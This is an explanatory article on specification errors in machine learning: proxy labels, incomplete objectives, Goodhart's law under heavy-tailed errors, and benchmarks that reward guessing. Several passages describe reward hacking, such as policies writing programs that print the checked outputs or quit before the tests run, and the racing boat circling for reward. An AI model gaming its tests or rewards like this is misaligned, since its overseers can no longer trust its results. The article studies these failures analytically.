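# Specification errors in machine learning: how wrong objectives, categories and definitions shape what systems learn

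## What a specification is and how it can be wrong

In machine learning, programmers do not write out the steps of a task. They write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the software's outputs do well on some measure of success. People define success by choosing the quantity to predict, the answers that count as correct, the categories, the tests and any written rules. Together, these choices make up the system's specification. A specification error is a difference between the specification and what its authors wanted. Better learning does not remove the error, because a system that learns a wrong specification perfectly will repeat the mistake in every case the mistake covers.

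### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the usual method with pictures of houses, cars, people and pets. Developers collect a large set of images and attach a category, the label, to each. During training the program takes in an image and puts out a score for every category. A formula, the loss, compares the scores with the label and returns one number, which is high when the labelled category got a low score. Then comes the adjustment, which LeCun (2016) wrote in a set of lecture slides as

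$$W_i \leftarrow W_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial E(W,X)}{\partial W_i}$$

Here $W_i$ is one parameter, $E$ is the loss on example $X$, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Each step calculates whether a small increase in the parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. A single example gives only a noisy estimate of that direction, so the path is somewhat random, but the loss falls over many steps. Developers then test the program on images that were not used in training.

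Nothing in this loop represents the truth except the label. A common loss for a yes-or-no question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the labelled answer. Take a group of images that look alike to the program, and suppose that labellers wrote "car" on a share $q$ of them. If the program gives "car" the probability $p$, its average loss on the group is

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

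which is smallest at $p = q$. The best classifier, judged by its own loss, therefore reproduces the habits of the labellers. If they slip at random on one car in ten, $q$ is 0.9 and "car" is still the top answer for every car. If their instructions told them to count delivery vans as cars, $q$ is 1 for vans, and the program will learn to call vans cars with full confidence. More images labelled the same way will only make it surer.

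### How reinforcement learning uses a score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs. Each output receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the model doesn't need examples of good outputs to copy. An objective is a number that training lowers, such as a loss, or raises, such as a reward.

For language models, the score usually comes from a reward model or a verifier. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the older method, which uses a reward model. Developers start with a model that can follow questions, collect people's preferences between answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then sample answers from the first model and rate them with the reward model. The newer method replaces the reward model with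 a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an output earns reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the simplest verifier, a function that returns 1 if the answer matches a stored correct answer and 0 otherwise.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a version of reinforcement learning in which the verifier gives a whole response a reward of +1 or −1, every word-piece in the response receives that reward, and the algorithm shifts the rewards so that they average zero within a batch. Suppose a batch holds eight attempts at a programming task and the verifier passes two. The average reward is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5, so after the shift each passing attempt has +1.5 and each failing attempt has −0.5. Training then makes every word-piece in the two passing attempts more likely and every word-piece in the six failing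 attempts less likely.

Suppose one of the two passing programs does not solve the task and only prints the output that the tests check for. It is a false positive, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and it gets the same +1.5 as the correct one. A correct program that fails because it prints an extra space is a false negative, and training makes the model less likely to produce it.

A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), compares human feedback with automatic checks as sources of reward. Human feedback is noisy and varies from person to person. Automatic checks are often less noisy, but they are available only where someone can verify the output objectively, and even then they usually measure only a narrow notion of quality. For example, a test suite can show that a program returns the right values, but not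 that anyone could maintain the code.

### Where people's choices come in

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow terms from the social sciences for the most consequential of these choices. A construct is something people care about but cannot record directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. A proxy is a recorded quantity they use instead, such as the change in pupils' test scores. The target variable is the recorded quantity that a prediction model learns to predict, and it is very often a proxy.

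Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a variable to represent a construct. Most began with the data they had and worked backwards. Participants weighed validity, meaning whether the variable measures the construct, against how well a model could predict the variable, how simple it was, what resources it required, and whether it would carry over to other places. They tended to compromise on validity first. One participant had a hard cutoff for predictive performance, 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, but validity has no such single number.

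Another participant in the study wanted to predict complications of diabetes and first chose a cardiovascular outcome, but it was hard to predict. The participant switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to biomarkers the model already used as inputs. The participant accepted this because the project was a demonstration of a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic. A third participant, who built an essay scorer with a top mark of six, used the standard accuracy measure from the literature and got a model that almost never gave a six. Some students resubmitted 30 to 60 times trying to get one. Fifteen interviews can't show how common such episodes are, but they do suggest that practitioners construct the target variable rather than find it ready-made in the data.

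Choosing the list of categories can also take a lot of work. One participant in Guerdan and colleagues' study needed labels for animal diseases, which had no mature classification. The participant worked with a vet to revise the definition of a disease 20 to 30 times, checking it against clinical notes, and was content to leave about 10% of cases mislabelled. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding choice is the reward model's training data or the verifier's code. A specification can also include written rules, such as instructions to labellers, criteria for marking an answer, and a developer's documents on how a language model should behave.

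### Three kinds of specification error

**A proxy can differ from the construct it stands for.** Suppose a city wants to repair its worst roads but trains a model to predict complaints. Repair crews will then go where residents complain most, which may not be where the roads are worst. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) discusses a similar problem in real systems that treat past salary as a measure of employee quality. These systems carry any unfairness in past pay into their new judgements.

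**Categories can overlap, leave cases out, or mix fact with judgement.** Suppose a parcel depot's only categories are "fragile", "heavy" and "suspicious". A stone vase fits two of them, a paperback fits none, and "suspicious" records a clerk's opinion. Labellers still have to label the vase and the paperback, and the classifier learns whatever habits they fall into. If its probabilities must add up to one over the listed categories, it has no way to indicate that the right category is missing.

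**Rules can contradict each other or be incomplete.** A library chatbot might be told to answer every question and never to reveal what a reader has borrowed. If a visitor asks who has the atlas, nothing in its instructions settles which rule takes priority. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a well-known robotics case of an incomplete rule. The designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the system flipped the block over, which put the bottom face on top. A fuller rule would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

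These kinds overlap. One could equally call the height of the bottom face a bad proxy for stacking. The division is mostly useful for deciding on a repair, since a wrong proxy requires different data, a bad category list requires new definitions and relabelling, and a bad rule has to be rewritten.

Two common faults are not specification errors. One is a stray labelling slip, where a tired labeller departs from sound instructions and a second labeller following the same instructions would correct the mistake. The other is a failure to learn, where a system falls short of a correct target because it had too few examples, too little training or a poor design. A specification error would leave the output wrong even if every label followed the instructions and the system learned the labels perfectly.

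Some errors are hard to classify. A data scientist in Guerdan and colleagues' study had a model that predicted coeliac test results with good accuracy, but then noticed that the patients with results were people who already looked ill to a doctor. The labels were right, but the sample didn't represent everyone who came into a general clinic, as the model was meant to, and the participant gave the project up. Krakovna and colleagues would probably count this as a specification error, since their "task specification" includes the choice of training environment. On the narrower definition, which covers only what people supply to define what counts as right, it is a sampling error.

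Ordinary testing is poor at finding specification errors because the test labels come from the same instructions as the training labels. The classifier that calls vans cars is marked correct because the test labels call them cars too. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) makes the general point that nobody has recorded the true outcome, so no one can learn the link between proxy and construct from past data in the way that a model learns to predict the proxy. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as theory about the construct or checks on how much the results change under different assumptions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists six aspects of construct validity and says that machine learning practitioners are most familiar with only one, whether a score predicts some external criterion.

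### Random and systematic error

More data cures some errors and leaves others untouched, and a short identity separates them. Let $t$ be the true value of something, $X$ a measurement of it, and $m$ the average of $X$ over endless repetitions. Write $X - t$ as $(X - m) + (m - t)$, square it, and take the average. The cross term vanishes because $X - m$ averages zero, which leaves

$$\underbrace{E[(X-t)^2]}_{\text{mean squared error}} = \underbrace{(m-t)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{E[(X-m)^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

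Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. Repeated readings from an accurate ruler vary around the true height, and their average approaches it. Heights that people report on dating sites tend to be too high, so their average is too high as well. In a study that Jacobs and Wallach cite, both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more.

In an invented example, a person is 170 cm tall. Half of the ruler readings are 167 and half are 173, so the bias is 0, the variance is 9 and the mean squared error is 9. Half of the self-reports are 172 and half are 174, so the bias is 3, the variance is 1 and the mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10. Single readings from the two sources are about equally inaccurate. But averaging 100 independent readings divides the variance by 100 and leaves the bias unchanged, so the mean squared error falls to 0.09 for the ruler and only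 to 9.01 for the self-reports.

A bias that is the same for everybody may do little harm. If everyone overstates their height by 3 cm, a system that only ranks people by height will still rank them correctly. The damage comes when the error follows a pattern in the cases, as it does if men add more than women. Training can pick up such a pattern like any other regularity, whereas random error does not depend on the features of the case or the output and so leaves nothing to learn. The same is true of rewards. A verifier that passes one wrong program in twenty at random favours no wrong program over another, but if it passes any program that quits before the tests run, the policy can learn to write programs that do so.

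Existing research suggests that the difference between a proxy label and the true label is not random in a number of settings, such as when arrests are used to measure crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggests that errors in labels have received less attention than errors in inputs, perhaps because analysts often assume that this difference is harmless random noise.

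### Where the idea comes from

People described the problem in organisations well before they met it in software. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published a paper in 1975 on reward systems that reward one behaviour while managers hope for another. Kerr's updated reprint, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), starts from the premise that most organisms find out what earns rewards and then do it, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, objected that organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so an apparently foolish reward may be deliberate. The objection also applies to machine learning, because whether a specification is wrong depends on what the people who wrote it wanted, and they can want things that conflict.

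Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money, and each chose the measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals explain some of that, but the economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a central banking blog, that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had targeted. His law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation; the Reserve Bank of Australia traces its first appearance to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a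 target ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that share the name, some of which have formal versions.

At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, put forward a similar law: the more a number is used in public decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, staff at an employment office rushed interviews when managers judged them by the number of cases they handled. When managers counted placements instead, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place.

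In Goodhart's and Campbell's examples, people see the target and change what they do. A prediction model can go wrong without any such reaction, because its target variable was wrong from the start. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) adapted Kerr's title to this situation in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, using examples from health care. The best-known case in that field is an algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias.

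Reinforcement learning is closer to Campbell's employment office, with the policy in place of the staff. Krakovna and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, defined "specification gaming" in 2020 as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and had gathered around 60 examples. In one, designers gave a boat in a racing game extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled, hitting the same blocks, without finishing the race. Researchers who train language models now more often call such behaviour reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues blamed the specification, not the learning algorithm, which had done what its designers built it to do. They also inferred that the same small mistake can do more harm as algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may miss a loophole and end up near the intended behaviour,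 while a stronger one finds the loophole.

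## What mathematics says about optimising the wrong target

Whether a better algorithm makes a specification error more harmful depends on the kind of error. More data cannot remove the error that a wrong label causes. Optimising an objective that leaves something out can help at first and hurt later. If a measure equals the goal plus some error, the outcome depends on how often that error is very large. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" makes guessing the best strategy. All of these results have proofs, but the proofs concern idealised systems, and some rely on strong assumptions.

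### A wrong label

Let $Y$ be the construct, $Y'$ the proxy that stands in for it, and $X$ the features that the model receives. Training on squared error looks for the function $f$ with the smallest average $(f(X)-Y')^2$. The decomposition into bias and variance works here too. For cases with features $x$, the average error is

$$\big(f(x)-E[Y' \mid X=x]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y' \mid X=x)$$

Only the first term depends on $f$, so the best prediction is $E[Y' \mid X=x]$, the average value of the proxy among cases with those features. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training converges on that function, which is calculated without using the construct $Y$.

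Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per unit of medical need on patients in group A, but only $700 on patients in group B, because they find it harder to get appointments. A model predicts spending from need and group, and a care programme admits anyone whose predicted spending reaches $9,000. Group A patients qualify at a need of 9, while group B patients qualify at 9,000/700, or about 12.9. The programme therefore turns away a group B patient with a need of 12 and admits a healthier patient from group A. With data on a few hundred patients, the model's estimate of group B's rate might fall between $650 and $750, which would put the threshold between 12 and 13.8. With data on millions, the estimates settle on $700 and 12.9, so more data makes the threshold more precise but doesn't remove the gap between the groups. Researchers have measured this kind of error in a real programme.

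The usual advice to give a model every available feature, on the grounds that useless ones should do no harm, can fail when the label is a proxy. If the model in the example is not given the group, and groups A and B are equally common at every level of need, it predicts spending of $850 per unit of need for everyone. Both groups then get in at a need of about 10.6, so the model ranks need better than before, although it predicts spending less accurately.

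*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives the general result. Let $\hat Y_X$ be the best prediction of the proxy from $X$ alone, and $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ the best prediction once the model also has some extra features $Z$. Then

$$E[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2]-E[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2]=\big(E[\mathrm{Var}(Y' \mid X)]-E[\mathrm{Var}(Y' \mid X,Z)]\big)-2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},Y \mid X)]$$

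The left side is the extra error that the larger model makes on the construct. The large bracket on the right is how much $Z$ improves prediction of the proxy, and it is never negative. The larger model therefore does better on the construct only if the covariance is positive and large enough to outweigh the bracket. This requires the extra features to move predictions in the direction of the construct among cases with the same $X$. In the spending example they don't, because group adds nothing about need once the model includes need. When $Z$ is a single feature that enters the prediction linearly, dropping it helps if, given $X$, its correlations with the construct and the proxy have opposite signs.

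The paper's main illustration is arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably also offend less in future. But police are more likely to arrest them again, so a model trained on arrests gives them a higher risk score. In simulations, adding neighbourhood to the model improved predictions of arrest but worsened predictions of offending when neighbourhood was only weakly linked to behaviour.

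The theorem doesn't settle which features to include in a particular application. The study used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, with real rearrests but simulated offending, because nobody records actual offending. Leaving location out helped under some assumptions about offending and hurt under others. The study also used health data, which did include a measure of later need. Of two models trained to predict cost, the one with 128 predictors, all about current health, found more high-need patients than the one with 150, which also included past costs and demographics. The usual advice to add more features is right if the proxy differs from the construct only by independent noise.

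Another option is to keep the proxy and correct for its errors. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, worked out what this requires for yes-or-no outcomes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of true negatives that the proxy records as positive, and $\beta$ the share of true positives that it misses. A case whose true probability is $\eta^*$ then has a positive proxy with probability

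$$\eta=(1-\beta)\,\eta^*+\alpha\,(1-\eta^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta^*=\frac{\eta-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Measurement errors in a proxy do more harm to a classifier when they are lopsided. If both error rates are 0.2, a true probability of 0.5 gives a proxy probability of 0.5, so a cutoff of one half is still in the right place. If the false positive rate $\alpha$ is 0 and the false negative rate $\beta$ is 0.4, the proxy probability is only 0.6 times the true one, and the same cutoff misses everyone whose true probability is between 0.5 and 0.83. In simulations with 60,000 cases, models trained without correcting for measurement error were right 75% of the time at the symmetric rates and 51% at the lopsided ones. At the lopsided rates, correcting with the true error rates raised accuracy to 74%, and correcting with estimated rates raised it to 69%. A model trained on the true outcome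 reached 77%. The uncorrected models had stopped improving by 50,000 cases.

Data on the proxy alone cannot determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Guerdan and colleagues estimate them from "anchors", which are outside facts about the construct. For instance, patients whom a definitive test has cleared have a true probability of 0 of having the disease, so the rate of positive proxies among them is $\alpha$. A second fact, such as the overall prevalence of the disease, then determines $\beta$.

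The method also assumes that the error rates are the same whatever a case's features. This assumption fails when spending tracks need differently in two groups. Suppose the correction uses $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.3$, but in one group the proxy misses half of the true positives. A patient in that group with a true probability of 0.5 has a proxy probability of 0.3, which the formula corrects only to 0.33. Analysts can use separate rates for each group, but then they need anchors for each.

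Two more assumptions are needed because past decisions, such as whether to treat someone, affect both the outcome and the proxy. The recorded features must capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of each decision.

### An incomplete objective

An objective that leaves things out can be a good guide for a while, unlike a wrong label, which is wrong from the first prediction. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with $L$ attributes, where a person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the state $s$ must satisfy $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only $J<L$ of the attributes, and the machine pushes the proxy towards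 its highest attainable value.

They prove (Theorem 1) that if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. To see why, suppose an unmentioned attribute ended above its floor. The machine could then reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process had not converged.

This need not be a disaster, since the floors might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition for disaster. If the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set for every $u$, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Roughly, the condition on these sets means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

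The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among those with utility at least $u$, which exists because that set is closed and bounded. From there the machine can again trade some of an unmentioned attribute for more of a mentioned one, which raises the proxy further. The highest attainable proxy value therefore lies outside the set, and a machine that keeps raising the proxy must leave it. The converse also holds. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a machine can optimise fully without permanently driving utility down.

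Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement quality are the easiest to measure, so the designers use their sum as the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts at (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) and raises the two proxy attributes together while keeping the sum of squares at its limit.

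| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy more than doubles before utility falls below its starting value, and the last 1% of improvement in the proxy lowers utility by nearly two units. The reason is what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. Here it is $1/(2s_i)$, where $s_i$ is the attribute's current value. At the start, a unit of resource adds about twice as much utility when spent on revenue as on diversity. When both are at 5, it adds the same amount to either. By the fourth row, a unit adds seven times as much utility when spent on diversity or well-being as on revenue or quality, yet the system is still taking resources from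 diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but it doesn't fully meet them. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, so the example needs floors at 0, and with those floors utility can't fall below 14.1. The recommender illustrates Theorem 1 and the turning point well, but not unlimited loss.

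One of the three proposed remedies is for the machine to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is safe but achieves almost nothing in the example, where holding diversity and well-being at 6.4 lets revenue and quality rise only from 3 to about 3.01. It also requires the machine to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. In the worst case even this fails, because the machine could destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the next revision. The only safe move is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it takes from unmentioned attributes only as much as it needs for the proxy. If the person then always chooses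 the most sensitive attributes for the proxy, and the machine moves slowly enough between revisions, every step raises utility. In the example, the person should choose revenue and quality until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop.

The last remedy combines the other two. At each revision, the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all other attributes fixed. If $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex, this process converges to the best feasible state.

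Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that every attribute draws on the same limited resources, so improving one leaves less for the others. A real recommender might find changes that improve both revenue and well-being, and while such changes remain, a crude proxy can be harmless. Regular revision, the proposed remedy, requires the person to know how much each attribute currently matters, including well-being, which the designers left out because it was so hard to measure.

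The machine also optimises completely, which trained models do not. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives three reasons: the model cannot represent the ideal function exactly, its data are finite, and training stops before it reaches the best parameters. A real system therefore stops partway, and in the table stopping early is good. The paper argues, however, that these shortfalls open a further gap between intention and behaviour. It also argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimisation. It is right that the proxy alone does not show where to stop, since nothing in the proxy's column marks 10 as the turning point. But saying that nobody can locate that point is too strong where people can check the true goal periodically during training.

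Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem through information. They ask how many bits about the designer's true preferences an objective must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. Their lower bound is

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(w)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any one outcome. The safety threshold is $v$, and $w$ is roughly the value obtained by maximising an arbitrary objective. The first factor appears because any given outcome will probably be unattainable, so the objective must also rank many fallbacks correctly. The second factor, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome.

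How alarming this is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With $v=0.5$, $w=0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or under a third of a megabyte. But for a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes might be necessary.

The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, which rules out the generalisation that machine learning depends on. An extended version allows generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes but not between them. The designer must also fix the objective before the system learns about its environment. Whether continually revising it would avoid the problem is an open question. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild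 condition, for any information budget above zero, some objective and some limited amount of optimisation together improve on the starting point. The recommender follows the same pattern, with gains before the losses.

### Errors with heavy tails

The recommender's proxy omits things, but a measure can also cover the right thing and be slightly off. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is a discrepancy independent of it. Optimisation means keeping only the candidates with the highest $M$. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because its discrepancy is large. How much each contributes depends on the tail of $\xi$, meaning how quickly larger discrepancies become less likely.

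Suppose $G$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. To reach a high score $m$, a perfect candidate ($G=1$) needs a discrepancy of at least $m-1$, while a worthless one ($G=0$) needs at least $m$.

If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the perfect candidate's advantage grows as $m$ rises, so harder selection keeps helping. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, where the goal is also normally distributed, the correlation between goal and measure among the selected candidates falls to zero, but extremely slowly.

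If the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, each additional unit makes it less likely by the same factor, so the advantage is the same at every $m$ above 1. With an average discrepancy of 0.1, selection raises the average goal from 0.5 to 0.9, but no higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further neither improves nor harms the goal.

Under a power law, very large discrepancies are much more common. Suppose the chance of a discrepancy above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-2.5}$. The perfect candidate is then $(m/(m-1))^{2.5}$ times as likely as the worthless one to reach a score of $m$, which is 5.7 times at $m=2$, 1.3 times at $m=10$ and 1.03 times at $m=100$. The ratio approaches 1 because extreme scores come almost entirely from extreme discrepancies. As the required score increases, the average goal value of the selected candidates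 rises at first and then falls back towards 0.5, the average from picking at random. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection does harm, although the harm here is only the loss of earlier gains.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that selection is safe if it keeps at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the candidates, where $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal before selection. With a correlation of 0.9, one can safely pick roughly the top half, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply when the goal is bounded and the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a power law. If the goal also follows a power law and has the heavier tail, the measure gets better under selection. In one case where the discrepancy had the heavier tail, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million,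 whereas the rule of thumb would have given a threshold near one in 256.

The results so far assume that the size of the error does not depend on the goal. Without that assumption, the harm can be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Selecting hard for high values of the measure then drives the average value of the goal towards minus infinity. An audit that checked only the error's average and variance would find nothing wrong.

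They also simulated a recommender whose users grow attached to what they have already seen. The measure and the goal differed only in the value used for the strength of this attachment, and their correlation was 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, where the best available score was 56,539. The simulation is a toy with hand-picked settings, but the gap came from a single wrong parameter and did not require a deliberately constructed distribution.

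In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. In one of the two cases they study, the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more. Selection then still pushes the goal up without limit, and the dependence changes only how fast it rises. If the variances are 1 and 0.25, the goal accounts for about 80% of a very high score when the two are independent, 73% when their covariance is 0.2, and 94% when it is −0.2. They call this case benign because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure disappears among the top candidates.

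In the other case, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the largest discrepancies occur where the goal is smallest. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. If the chance of a discrepancy above $x$ is $x^{-2}$, the average goal among candidates scoring above 100 is about 0.0001. If it is $x^{-3}$, the average is about 0.000001. A lighter tail improves the outcome when the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so predicting the outcome requires knowing which candidates tend to have large errors as well as the weight of the tail.

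This is a problem for reinforcement learning, because training selects very hard for reward and a policy can learn to produce the outputs with the largest errors. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that this penalty is no safeguard when the reward has a heavy tail, because some policy always has an enormous reward, a small penalty and little true value. The theorems don't establish which real rewards have heavy tails, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measuring this task by task.

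### Scores that reward guessing

A test can mark every answer correctly and still teach the wrong behaviour. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $p$ is above zero.

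Now subtract $k$ points for a wrong answer. Answering earns

$$p-k(1-p)$$

on average, which is above zero only if $p>k/(k+1)$. With a penalty of 3, guessing pays only above 75% confidence. To set the threshold at a confidence $t$, the penalty has to be $t/(1-t)$. (For $t=0.75$ the paper's text gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, knows 60 of the answers, and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If each right answer earns one point and wrong answers lose nothing, the model averages 70 points when it guesses and scores 60 when it abstains. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the same model still scores 60 by abstaining but averages −20 by guessing, because its guesses add about 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

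Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which used a graded scale, could still score an abstention below a passable answer containing falsehoods. They conclude that extra hallucination tests won't fix the problem while the main benchmarks reward guessing, and that those benchmarks should penalise wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) restates their argument in *Nature*.

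They also want each question to state the confidence threshold in its instructions. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model may score higher under one penalty and a bold model under another, and developers will argue over which penalty is fair. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of products that look up documents before answering, deliberately hid the threshold to measure how readily the products abstain by default. It applied a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%, after the products had answered.

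The derivation explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues address that with a separate statistical argument about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

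A penalty works as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will keep answering under a penalty of 3, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. If the grader mistakenly accepts one wrong answer in ten, the confidence above which answering raises the expected score falls from 75% to about 72%. The diagnosis also relies on the claim that developers train models towards the tests on public leaderboards. That is a claim about how companies behave, and it doesn't follow from a theorem about the best way to take a test.

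Someone must also choose the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty would ideally reflect the harm done, but the harm varies too much between uses and users for this to be practical, so they settle for explicit, somewhat arbitrary thresholds. A threshold of 75% might suit a trivia quiz but be far too low for a question about drug doses.

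## Audits of image categories, coding tests, formal statements and written rules

An audit checks a specification already in use against what its authors wanted. Ordinary test scores can't reveal a mismatch, so someone has to look at the photographs again, read the tests, or compare a formal theorem with the original problem. Researchers have audited the categories of a famous image collection, the tests that grade programs, theorems written for a proof checker, and the rules that developers write for language models. Besides faults, they often found signs of what models had learned from them.

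### Overlapping categories in ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. Its best-known part, ImageNet-1k, became the standard test for image classifiers. It has 1,000 categories, more than a million training images, and 50,000 validation images on which researchers measure accuracy. Each image has one label, and a classifier's answer usually counts as correct only if it matches that label.

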